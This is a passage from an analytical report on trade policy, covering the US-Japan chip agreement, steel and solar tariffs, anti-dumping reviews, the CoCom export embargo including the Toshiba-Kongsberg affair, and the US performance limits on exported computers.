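Booming demand for computers also contributed to the increase. The EPROM, another type of memory chip, helps separate this effect from that of the agreement. EPROMs also had minimum prices, but their price did not jump. American firms had never stopped making them, and Japanese firms held much less of the market. The minimum prices therefore produced large rents only where Japanese firms dominated supply and could restrict it together. DRAM prices also stayed well above the official minimum from 1989, which suggests that the Japanese firms had learned to coordinate through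 MITI's production cuts.

Irwin quotes a rough estimate by Hufbauer and Elliott that foreign producers gained $835 million from the agreement, American chipmakers gained $260 million and buyers lost $1.2 billion. They also attribute about 2,300 American chip jobs to the agreement, at a cost to buyers of roughly $520,000 per job. By another rough calculation, computer manufacturing lost one job for each job the agreement saved in DRAM production.

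The American DRAM makers that gained most were Texas Instruments and Micron, whose sales grew sixfold between 1986 and 1988. No American firm that had left the DRAM market came back. Seven companies, including IBM, backed a joint venture to make the chips at home, but it collapsed in January 1990 because other large buyers would not commit. The high prices attracted new competitors from South Korea, including Samsung.

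### How the computer makers organised

Computer makers were larger and far more numerous than the chipmakers who wanted the agreement, but for more than two years they achieved little. One of their trade associations also had chipmakers as members, and another had Japanese firms. In July 1988 the computer maker Tandem asked the board of the first association to seek urgent changes to the agreement, but the board essentially ignored the request.

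Early in 1989 the chief executives of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded their own group, the Computer Systems Policy Project. They charged other firms $50,000 to join and made the chip agreement their first project. IBM was also the world's largest chip producer, but it made chips for its own machines. The group copied the chipmakers' methods. Chief executives lobbied in person, approached sympathetic politicians and presented positions the whole industry had agreed on.

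American trade officials, who had heard mainly from the chipmakers, told the two industries to settle the matter between themselves. In October 1990 the two industries announced a joint proposal. The government would stop setting minimum prices but would handle new dumping complaints quickly, and foreign firms would have until the end of 1992 to reach 20 per cent of the Japanese market. The June 1991 agreement largely followed the proposal. It also moved the 20 per cent figure from the secret letter into the public text, although both governments said it was not a guarantee.

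The minimum prices lasted their full five-year term. They were not renewed, because the computer makers who paid them had organised in time for the renewal negotiation. The market-share target was renewed; it did not raise the computer makers' costs, and they had little objection to it. The end date helped the computer makers by giving them a negotiation to prepare for, but it would have been much less useful before 1989, when they had no organisation of their own.

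### Steel: one restraint with an end date and one without

In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs on steel for three years. The rate on flat steel, the main product, was to fall from 30 per cent to 24 and then 18. Steelmakers and the United Steelworkers union had campaigned for the tariffs after a wave of bankruptcies. Firms that buy steel, such as makers of car parts, formed a coalition opposed to the tariffs and complained of high prices and shortages. The administration weakened the tariffs by exempting hundreds of products, but it kept the published rates.

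The Safeguards Agreement can make exporting countries wait three years before they retaliate, but only if the safeguard follows the agreement's rules. The European Union and other exporters argued that the steel tariffs did not. In November 2003 the WTO's appeal judges agreed, and the European Union prepared to put duties on about $2.2 billion of American exports from mid-December. Bush removed the tariffs on 4 December, more than fifteen months early, and said they had achieved their purpose.

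The timing suggests that the threat of retaliation determined when Bush ended the tariffs. Steel users had complained since early 2002 without success, though their complaints meant that he had support at home when he gave way.

President Trump's 2018 steel tariff met similar opposition but survived. He imposed it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a President restrict imports that threaten national security. The section requires no vote on injury by the Trade Commission, sets no maximum term and does not require the President to lower the rate over time. The tariff began at 25 per cent with no end date. The European Union retaliated within months, American steel users objected again, and a WTO panel ruled against the tariff in December 2022. The Biden administration let some allies ship limited amounts tariff-free but kept the tariff for other countries. In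 June 2025 Trump doubled the rate to 50 per cent for most suppliers.

Retaliation and organised buyers were therefore not enough to end a steel tariff. Part of the difference was political, since Bush complied with the WTO ruling, while the Trump and Biden administrations denied that the WTO could review a national security decision. The legal basis also mattered, because Bush could end his tariffs early and describe them as a temporary measure that had achieved its purpose. Nobody had promised that the 2018 tariffs would be temporary, so their opponents had no set date on which to demand that the government justify them.

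### Solar panels: a safeguard expires and a national-security tariff replaces it

The solar safeguard began with a petition in May 2017 from Suniva, an American manufacturer. All four commissioners found injury, according to PVTIME's *US Solar 201 Tariff Expires After Eight-Year Protection Period* (2026). From February 2018 the United States charged a 30 per cent tariff on imported panels. It charged the same rate on imported solar cells, the components that turn light into electricity, but only after the first 2.5 gigawatts each year. This allowance helped American firms that assembled panels from foreign cells and wanted both cheap cells and protection from imported panels.

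The rate fell by five points a year at first, although Trump raised the planned fourth-year rate from 15 to 18 per cent. In February 2022 President Biden extended the safeguard for four years. He also doubled the duty-free allowance for cells to 5 gigawatts, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs and Quotas on Solar Cells Revised, Extended* reports. The extension cut the rate by a quarter of a point a year, from 14.75 to 14 per cent, which met the requirement to loosen the safeguard. Each cut saved the importer 50 cents on a $200 panel.

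Exceptions weakened the restraint more than those cuts did. For long periods the tariff did not apply to bifacial panels, which generate electricity from both sides and are common in large solar farms. The United States also dropped the tariff on Canadian products after a dispute panel under the North American trade agreement ruled that it had wrongly included them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Drops Section 201 Tariffs on Solar Products from Canada*. But the government could also revoke exceptions, as Biden did for bifacial panels in June 2024, according to USTR's *Section 201 Investigations*.

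Falling prices also weakened the tariff. According to USITC data, the average value of imported cells and panels, including duty, fell 45 per cent, from $337 per kilowatt in 2023 to $186 in 2025. A tariff of about 14 per cent could not offset that. American output of cells and panels still rose over those two years, but the producers' operating results worsened. Congress had introduced subsidies for domestic solar factories in 2022, so it is hard to credit the tariff with the growth in output.

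The solar safeguard ended on 6 February 2026, after exactly eight years. Patel notes in *The Section 201 solar tariff just died* that the government had no power to renew it. Under the WTO's waiting rule, a new solar safeguard could not begin until February 2034.

In July 2025, seven months before the safeguard expired, the Commerce Department began a national-security investigation into imports of polysilicon, the purified silicon in computer chips and most solar panels. It acted under section 232, the law behind the 2018 steel tariffs. On 6 August 2026 Trump announced a 15 per cent tariff and minimum import prices for solar products, both to start on 4 December. The tariff is slightly higher than the last safeguard rate, and the measures also cover the materials used to make solar cells.

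White & Case's *President Trump orders tariffs and price floors in polysilicon Section 232 action* (2026) notes that the proclamation justifies the action mainly by the needs of the chip industry, although the only finished goods it taxes are solar components. The proclamation also describes the new measures as a replacement for the safeguard. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives* (2026) links the two industries on the grounds that the country cannot make enough chips without a secure domestic supply of polysilicon, and White & Case explains that polysilicon plants need the solar industry's large orders to stay profitable. The argument may be sound, but the action also entrenched protection for solar manufacturers by renewing it under a different statute ten months after the safeguard reached its legal limit.

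### What the new solar price floor costs, and who collects it

The minimum price for a solar panel is $0.38 per watt of capacity. Joule Post's *US Solar Module Price Floor Hits US$0.38 per Watt* (2026) gives the example of a panel that an importer buys for $0.25 per watt. The importer owes the $0.13 difference as a duty, plus 15 per cent of the purchase price, or nearly $0.04, so the panel costs about $0.42 per watt. An importer who cannot document a first American sale at or above the minimum owes the full $0.38 instead of the $0.13, which raises the total to about $0.67.

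In the first case the Treasury collects the missing $0.13, whereas Japanese chipmakers kept the increase in the price of their DRAMs. But a foreign panel maker could raise its price to $0.38 and keep the extra $0.13 itself. The importer would then owe only the 15 per cent tariff and pay about $0.44 in total, slightly more than before. Whether the panel maker can do this will depend on how hard foreign sellers compete for American customers, as it did with memory chips.

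The solar industry disagreed about the new measures. S&P Global's *Trump unveils solar trade actions to boost US supply chain; industry split* (2026) names First Solar as a major winner. Most of its panels are made without polysilicon, so the measures don't apply to them but do raise competitors' costs. *Solarzölle* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports that two other firms with American factories, Qcells and T1 Energy, also welcomed the decision, while the main solar trade association warned of higher energy costs. It also cites an estimate by the investment bank Guggenheim that a complete solar installation would cost about 12 per cent more if American production did not expand.

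Large buyers may be able to negotiate exemptions. The Commerce Department can let a company import solar products without the new duties, in proportion to what it invests in American factories. It can also change the minimum prices and, with the US Trade Representative, relax the measures for countries that adopt similar ones. A developer that can afford to build a factory may therefore do better by seeking an exemption than by joining a campaign against the tariff. Smaller buyers could then lose their strongest allies.

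### Five-year reviews of anti-dumping duties

Anti-dumping duties also have an end date, but a weaker one than safeguards have. Since 1995, WTO rules have required governments to remove these duties after five years unless a review finds that dumping and injury would probably continue or return without them. A government can extend a safeguard only once, but it can renew an anti-dumping duty after every such review, without limit, so the duty can last for decades.

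The test in these reviews also favours renewal. Under a policy the Commerce Department published in 1998, continued dumping normally counts as evidence that the duty is still necessary. If the exporter has stopped selling to the United States, that normally counts too, on the reasoning that it could not compete at a fair price. To avoid both findings, an exporter has to keep up its sales without dumping while it pays the duty, which is difficult. However, the department revokes a duty if no American producer responds to the notice of review. The reviews are therefore better at removing duties that no producer still wants, as Harley-Davidson no longer wanted its own, than at ending those that a producer will defend.

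Solar products show the difference between the two kinds of deadline. When the safeguard reached its limit, separate anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on cells and panels from several countries stayed in force. Those duties apply only to named countries, which weakens them. In 2025 the United States imposed new ones on solar products from Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Cambodia. Imports from Vietnam fell from 20.9 gigawatts in 2024 to 3.7 in 2025, and imports from Thailand fell from 15.9 to 6.2, while imports from Indonesia rose from 2.0 to 19.8 and those from Laos from 2.0 to 9.9. American manufacturers responded with new cases against Indonesia, Laos and India, and any duties that result will have their own five-year reviews.

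## The Cold War technology embargo (CoCom), 1949 to 1994

The American government could end a steel tariff alone, but it needed its allies' help to run an effective embargo on the Soviet Union. A Soviet buyer refused by an American firm could often get a similar machine from France, West Germany or Japan. From January 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris. It began with seven members and had seventeen by 1989, including Japan and every NATO country except Iceland.

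### An embargo without a treaty

CoCom rested on a gentlemen's agreement. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted that the members had ever written it down. Secrecy protected governments whose voters might have opposed an embargo or whose laws might have conflicted with one. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if parliaments had to ratify it, because some members, notably France, would not acknowledge it publicly.

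CoCom's members kept one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Most disputes concerned the industrial list. Members agreed to embargo some goods on it, limit how much they sold of others, and monitor how buyers used the rest. Each government then wrote the lists into its own law, issued its own licences and punished its own firms for violations.

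A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to request an exception for that sale. CoCom's members considered these requests every week, and any member could block a sale by objecting. A government could still allow the sale by declaring a national interest, but a State Department official counted only about 12 such cases in thirty years. Governments found it easier not to submit a request at all. A CIA paper calls self-reporting perhaps CoCom's greatest weakness, because it let dishonest exporters, and occasionally governments, avoid the controls.

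At first, American aid gave the United States leverage over its allies. In 1949 Western Europe received $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of its trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2 billion and that trade had grown to $2.5 billion. Under the Battle Act of 1951, a country that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc could lose its American aid, but no president ever cut off aid under the act. Instead, American officials agreed to exceptions for allied sales, which gave the president grounds to continue the aid.

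### How the lists changed

CoCom kept its lists secret, so researchers had to estimate their length from interviews and from the lists that some members published. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* reproduces one set of estimates.

| Date | Items under embargo |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| September 1969 | 156 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

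The list more than tripled in just over two years, mostly during the Korean War. After the war European governments pressed for cuts, and by 1958 the members had removed well over half the items. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that in the late 1950s and the 1960s the United States generally accepted its allies' preference for a short list, and that the embargo worked reasonably well. For this period the article relies on *Economic Containment*, a 1992 history of CoCom by Michael Mastanduno, who co-wrote the article.

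During détente, the easing of East–West tension in the 1970s, the embargo list barely changed in length, but exceptions weakened the embargo. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says that members approved thousands of exceptions a year. That looks too high, because the annual counts in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* range from 836 to 1,646 for 1974 to 1977. Members rarely refused requests, rejecting only 12 of 1,380 in 1974.

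The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended this leniency. According to the National Academies, the United States persuaded its partners to adopt a no-exceptions policy. It also pressed them to tighten limits on personal computers, including models in common commercial use. In 1982 CoCom held its first high-level meeting since its founding.

In 1990 and 1991, as the Soviet bloc broke up, CoCom's members replaced the industrial list with a much shorter one. They disbanded CoCom in March 1994, but many of its restrictions stayed in force until 1996, according to *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

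### How one member's exceptions invited another's

The United States wanted the strictest embargo but also requested the most exceptions, making 798 of the 1,798 requests considered in 1975. This was largely because it led in computers, which made up 63 per cent of the value of exceptions approved in 1977. The members rejected 31 requests that year, none of them American, and the United States had objected to 30 of the 31.

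Allied officials suspected that Washington was using the embargo to help American firms. CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days, and American officials often took much longer, which added to the suspicion. The delays may have been innocent, because several departments had to review each request and some officials didn't know about the deadline. American executives had their own suspicions about France, West Germany and Japan, but *Multilateral Export Control Policy* found that their evidence was mostly anecdotal.

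These suspicions mattered because refusing to sell is worthwhile only if other suppliers refuse too. Suppose a French firm and a Japanese firm can both make a $5 million machine that the Soviet navy wants. If both refuse, each gives up a possible order and the navy goes without. If the French firm sells, the Japanese firm's refusal only gives its rival the order. Each firm therefore has to believe that the other will refuse, which CoCom's secrecy made hard to check.

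American sales weakened that belief. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The machines probably helped improve the guidance of Soviet missiles. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that as the United States asked for more exceptions, other members did too, and that some ignored CoCom altogether.

France also influenced American export decisions. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how the Cyril Bath Company, an American firm, applied in 1976 to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The American government refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry. It reversed its decision after learning that the buyer could get such presses from France, and it asked CoCom for an exception. Investigators found that French exporters had already sold such presses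 without seeking approval, but France never admitted this, so CoCom rejected the American request. Cyril Bath, which had followed the rules, lost the sale even though the Soviet Union already had the French presses.

### The sale of propeller machines to the Soviet navy

In the mid-1970s Soviet officials tried to buy advanced milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba. The firm refused, then saw a French competitor, Ratier-Forest, apparently fill the order. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* takes this account from an investigation that Toshiba commissioned, and the company had an interest in presenting the French sale as provocation. But there is other evidence of French sales. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Toshiba employees who later visited a Soviet shipyard on the Baltic said they had seen a machine from another French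 company, Forest Line, cutting a propeller suitable for quiet submarines. The French government defended the Ratier-Forest sale, which had influenced Toshiba, by saying the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

The Soviet navy wanted quieter propellers because a spy ring in the US Navy had told it that the Americans were tracking its submarines by their noise. When Soviet buyers returned in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president told his export manager to do whatever was necessary to win the order. In 1981 the firm agreed to sell four machines that could move in nine independent directions, or axes, as they shaped a propeller. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers to control them. Both firms stated on their export documents that the machines had two axes, which was within CoCom's limit, and were going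 to a civilian plant in Leningrad. In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold four five-axis machines in a second disguised deal, without Kongsberg.

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, approved both exports without discovering the deception. According to Japanese officials, the Moscow manager of a trading firm involved in the sale threatened in December 1985 to reveal it unless someone paid him, then wrote to CoCom when nobody did. MITI questioned Toshiba Machine, but the firm's executives repeated their false account and employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. American officials raised the matter with Japan twice in 1986, and Japan denied it both times. Norway began a serious investigation early in 1987. Japan did so only after American newspapers had reported the sales, and it admitted the violation by July.

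The Norwegian investigation showed that the Toshiba machines were a small part of a trade that had begun years earlier. From 1974 to 1984, a Kongsberg subsidiary sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices through other countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. The police also found signs that American companies had broken the rules.

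### The American reaction

Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Japan banned Toshiba Machine for a year from trading with the Soviet bloc, raised the maximum prison sentence for breaking CoCom's rules from three years to five, and planned to more than double its staff of 34 export inspectors. The Reagan administration preferred such reforms to American sanctions, which it thought Japan would see as an attack on the whole country.

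Congress wanted to punish the companies. One proposal would have banned all Toshiba's exports to the United States for up to five years, costing the company up to $2.8 billion a year. Toshiba hired lobbyists, who argued alongside the administration that the parent company had known nothing about its subsidiary's sales. By the summer of 1987 they were making progress, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's personal account. That August the CIA told the administration that it had strong but inconclusive evidence against the parent company in a separate case, involving transfers of microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Toshiba and the Japanese government denied the allegation.

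Congress passed sanctions in August 1988 that were much milder than the toughest proposal. The National Archives' *Executive Orders* records a three-year ban, with exceptions, on federal purchases from Toshiba, Toshiba Machine and two Kongsberg companies. A three-year import ban covered only products of Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, according to the U.S. Customs Service. Toshiba could therefore keep selling televisions and computers to American consumers.

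The extent of the military damage is uncertain. A Pentagon official estimated that the machines had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years, and that the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to recover its advantage. But the CIA officer recalls that many in the Defense Department were using the case to seek more submarine funding, so they had reason to prefer a high estimate. It would also be hard to separate the effect of eight Toshiba machines from that of the French and Norwegian equipment.

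### Whether the embargo slowed the Soviet Union

The best-known estimate of CoCom's failure also came from the Pentagon, which calculated that the American lead over the Soviet Union in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. It blamed Soviet acquisition of Western technology. The calculation used documents from a defector who had worked in the KGB department responsible for acquiring that technology. Such documents could show what the Soviet Union obtained, but not how fast its engineers would have progressed without it.

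The starting figure is also doubtful. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export-control work, put the American lead in electronics at only two to five years. If the two estimates measured the same thing, Pentagon experts disagreed about the lead by at least five years, nearly as much as the decline the Pentagon later reported. Mountain credited export controls with part of the lead, but he had an interest in saying that his programme worked.

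Philip Hanson, a specialist on Soviet technology who had no such interest, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. Much of the evidence fits a modest delay. The Soviet Union employed about a thousand KGB agents to steal foreign technology, which it would hardly have needed to do if it could have bought everything openly. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology that the Soviet Union held.

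However, the Soviet economy was also bad at using what it obtained. Installing new equipment could make factory managers miss their production quotas. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western plant, Western firms were using newer technology. The embargo probably delayed Soviet progress, but nobody has separated its effect from that of central planning well enough to estimate the delay reliably in years.

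### Whether the list kept growing

CoCom's list fits poorly with the argument in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that controls tend to widen until enforcement weakens and allies defect. The list grew quickly only during the Korean War. It shrank by more than half over the next six years, and was about the same length in 1976 as in 1969. The number of items measures strictness imperfectly, because one item can cover a single machine or a whole class of computers. Still, the cuts of the 1950s and 1990–91 show that members could shorten the list when the threat seemed smaller.

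Enforcement also weakened in the 1970s, when exceptions multiplied even though the list stayed at about 150 items. The French sale that influenced Toshiba dates from the same period. Détente and commercial rivalry explain that decline better than growth in the list does.

The argument fits the separate American list much better. In 1976 a Pentagon panel recommended controlling the knowledge needed to design and make products as well as the products, and the Defense Department later compiled an 800-page list of critical technologies. Several allies replied that they had no legal power to control knowledge. According to Wrubel, the Commerce Department's list had 214 numbered categories by the late 1980s, but only 124 of them matched CoCom's list.

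Allied governments openly defied the United States when it tried to impose its wider controls on their firms. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the United States banned foreign companies from using American technology in a Soviet pipeline that would supply gas to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to ignore the ban and fulfil their contracts. The dispute supports the article's warning about defection. It also suggests why CoCom's list stayed shorter than the American one, since additions needed every member's consent and the allies often withheld it.

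### What the Wassenaar Arrangement dropped

In 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser body, replaced CoCom. Its 42 participating countries include Russia and other former targets of the embargo. They share a control list and exchange information about their exports, but they have not agreed to refuse sales to any particular country.

The most important change was that members lost their veto over one another's sales. Under CoCom, one objection could block an exception, and governments rarely overrode an objection openly. Wassenaar lets each government decide whether to license an item on the shared list. Its rules would allow France to sell a machine that the United States would refuse to export, even if American officials objected.

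A veto would not have worked with such a broad membership, because Russia could have used it to block Western sales. Even without a veto, Russia has obstructed updates to the list as its relations with the West have worsened. The United States has therefore had to negotiate separately with other supplier countries, as it did with the Netherlands and Japan over chipmaking tools. When they did not agree, as with its limits on computer exports in the 1990s, it could restrict its own firms but not their foreign competitors.

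## Performance limits on exported computers, 1992 to 2006

Two years after CoCom disbanded, the United States sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports and set a performance threshold for each tier. It combined tiers and thresholds again for AI chips in 2025. For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the threshold rose 27-fold between January 1996 and January 2002. American computer makers had lobbied for the increases, but ordinary computers were also becoming much faster.

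### MTOPS and the four country tiers

Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of raw speed rather than of how fast a machine would run a particular program. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) reports that in 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS. The department raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994.

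The tiers began in January 1996. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report from the congressional audit office, sets out how they worked.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan, Canada, Australia and Western Europe | Not required at any speed |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, South Africa, Poland and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
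| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, above 2,000 for military buyers and weapons programmes |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Almost any computer |

Officials assigned each country to a tier based partly on its weapons programmes, its own export controls and its relations with the United States. Exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer in tier 3 was civilian. A Chinese company with no military connection could buy a 5,000-MTOPS machine without a licence, but sometimes only the American government had the information to determine whether a company had such a connection.

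### The Stanford study and its critics

The Commerce and Defense Departments took their main evidence from a study they had commissioned from Seymour Goodman and two colleagues at Stanford University. The researchers concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widely available to control, and that those of up to 7,000 would be by 1997. They also found that many American national-security programs needed either about 7,000 MTOPS or at least 10,000. The new thresholds matched these figures, at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in tier 3 and 10,000 for tier 2.

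The researchers considered a computer uncontrollable once tracking it cost more than government and industry were willing to pay. Customers begin to replace a model about two years after its launch, for example, and the maker may not know where the old machines go. Small, cheap computers sold in large numbers through dealers are also harder to track than a few large ones that the maker sells directly.

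GAO found little evidence for the study's conclusions. The researchers had obtained their market information from computer companies, which stood to gain from higher thresholds. They had not estimated the cost of tracking, and their estimates of how many machines would make it difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. The departments had also asked them to assess how countries such as China could use the computers for military purposes, but they did not, because the government had not collected the necessary data. The Defense Department made no threat assessment of its own. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had set the military threshold at 2,000 MTOPS when the researchers had called much faster machines uncontrollable.

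GAO also checked whether tier 3 countries could buy comparable machines elsewhere. American firms' only global competitors were three Japanese companies, two of which reported no sales to tier 3. A German company had made several sales there. Japan and Germany had export controls similar to the American ones. According to GAO's sources, the most powerful confirmed Chinese, Indian and Russian machines reached only about 2,000 to 2,500 MTOPS.

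The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept because so many computers were already in use around the world. This argument has some merit, since a Chinese institute that cannot buy a Japanese computer may still find a second-hand American one. But if most of the computers in circulation are American, American export policy helps determine how many are available. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency made much the same point to GAO.

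The Energy Department completed a study of the nuclear risks in June 1998, two and a half years after the thresholds rose. The department concluded that faster computers would help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. It also concluded that India and Pakistan might now make better use of machines of just 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, because both had collected data from nuclear tests that May. Computers therefore became useful to a weapons programme at some of the speeds that the Stanford researchers thought nobody could control.

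### Fewer licences and sales to weapons laboratories

The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. Exports grew from 301 machines to 3,330 over the same period, even though the later count left out computers below 2,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 countries received 5.5 per cent of the machines exported between January 1996 and September 1997, including 77 for China and 19 for India, all without individual licences.

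Some computers went to weapons laboratories. GAO reports that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory received 17 without the required licences. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how 16 IBM computers reached Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, after the United States had refused several Russian requests for computers for nuclear work. The United States first insisted that Russia return them, but after two years of negotiation it settled for their transfer to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

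American officials also found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. A distributor in Hong Kong had allegedly sold it without a licence. The computer was returned to the United States in November 1997.

### What Congress required in the 1998 defence act

These sales prompted Congress to restore some government review. In a statement to a 1999 hearing, Floyd Spence, chairman of the House Committee on Armed Services, said that reports of the Russian and Chinese sales had led him to co-write a provision on computers in the defence act for fiscal 1998 (House Committee on Armed Services, *U.S. Policy Regarding High-Performance Computer Exports*, 2000). The act became law on 18 November 1997 (GAO, *Export Controls*, 1999). McLoughlin and Fergusson mistakenly call it partly a response to the report of the Cox Committee, a House inquiry into technology transfers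 to China. The House created that committee in 1998, and its public report appeared in May 1999.

The act introduced a notice level, separate from the licence thresholds. For example, an American firm that wanted to sell a 4,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian company in China did not automatically need a licence, because the civilian threshold was 7,000. But the computer exceeded the notice level of 2,000 for tier 3, which included China, so the firm had to tell the Commerce Department about the sale, and Commerce informed the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. If any of the four departments objected within ten days, the firm had to apply for a licence.

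The act also slowed future changes. Before raising the notice level, the President had to send Congress a justification and wait 180 days. The justification had to cover foreign supply, all significant military uses of the newly freed computers and how those uses would affect national security. The President also had to wait 120 days before moving most countries out of tier 3. Commerce had to make a post-shipment verification visit to every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported to tier 3, whether or not the sale had needed a licence.

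A GAO official told the committee that exporters had filed 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999. The departments let 828 sales go ahead without a licence and required applications for 101. They approved 16 of those applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without action, which in practice blocked those sales. The process therefore stopped 85 sales, or 9 per cent of those notified. In nine of the 101 cases, the buyer had received American computers without a licence before the act.

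Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear proliferation, told the committee that the process had "performed brilliantly". It had stopped Digital Equipment, for instance, from selling a computer to an Indian company whose reactors produced plutonium. Milhollin was not neutral, since he had urged Congress to pass the provision. The 85 blocked sales show only that officials had suspicions, not that the buyers would have misused the computers. Still, the exporters had presented these sales as civilian, and without the act nobody in government would have reviewed them first.

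The inspections worked much less well. By November 1998 Commerce had checked only 104 of the 390 computers exported in fiscal 1998 that required a visit. Almost two-thirds of the unchecked computers were in China, which had allowed no inspections before June 1998. Many of the sales fell outside the agreement that China signed that month. By January 2002 more than 700 checks in China were overdue, although some concerned computers that no longer needed controls. A completed visit showed only that the computer was in the right place, and Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that a user could easily conceal what the machine was doing.

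### How fast the thresholds rose

The act did not stop the executive from raising the licence thresholds. A single threshold applied before 1996. In January 2001, the government merged tier 2 into tier 1.

| Announced | Tier 2 (MTOPS) | Tier 3, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Tier 3, military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
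| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | no limit | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | no limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The notice level followed the military threshold after a delay. It stayed at 2,000 MTOPS until early 2000, when it rose to 6,500, and it rose again to 12,500 that August. Congress cut the waiting period from 180 days to 60 in October 2000. As a result, the next two increases took effect only three weeks apart. *High Performance Computers* (2002), part of a Commerce Department report, gives the dates as 28 February 2001 for the rise to 28,000 and 20 March for the rise to 85,000.

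The licence threshold for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in six years, a 27-fold increase, or a doubling about every 15 months. The threshold for military buyers rose 95-fold over the same period, doubling about every 11 months.

The civilian threshold rose at a similar pace to the performance of ordinary computers. In 1998, a desktop with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip scored 408 MTOPS, so the threshold of 7,000 equalled about 17 such machines. By mid-1999, a desktop with a Pentium III chip scored about 1,300, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, so the same threshold equalled about five. In 2004, most new desktops scored between 6,000 and 12,000, so the threshold of 190,000 equalled 16 to 32 of them.

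These comparisons are rough because MTOPS ratings were inconsistent for new chip designs. They still suggest that the civilian threshold became much stricter while it stayed fixed, and that the later increases made it as loose as it had been earlier or somewhat looser. The military threshold equalled about five desktops in 1998 and 16 to 32 in 2004, the same as the civilian threshold, so it became looser even at the low end of that range.

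### Lobbying for the increases

The computer industry lobbied for months before the July 1999 increase. It argued that foreign manufacturers could exceed the American thresholds by combining several processors in one machine. Senate majority leader Trent Lott and other Republicans in Congress wrote to President Clinton in support. George W. Bush, then a presidential candidate, also backed the industry. So did Christopher Cox, although his committee had just criticised computer sales to China. The White House had delayed the announcement to avoid partisan attacks.

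The Defense Department won two concessions in negotiations within the government. It kept a lower threshold for military buyers, which lasted only until August 2000, and it refused to let the thresholds rise automatically with computer speeds. With automatic increases, the industry would not have needed to lobby each time, and officials would have lost the occasion to consider what a faster machine could do for a foreign army.

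In practice, officials often skipped that question. GAO found that the July 1999 justification discussed the economic importance of the computer industry instead of the effect on national security, which the act required it to address. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 justification covered 22 military uses, although an earlier study for the government had listed 172 up to the new threshold. The government also did not define "widely available" or "uncontrollable", so outsiders could not check whether a computer met the description.

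The January 2002 increase depended most directly on the industry's claims. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) traces it to an August 2001 letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of manufacturers and trade associations. Industry representatives told the Defense Department that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, with a combined score of nearly 190,000 MTOPS, would flood the market early in 2002. The President's report to Congress named ten companies that would sell them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys, which had an executive co-chairing the coalition, was making such a server.

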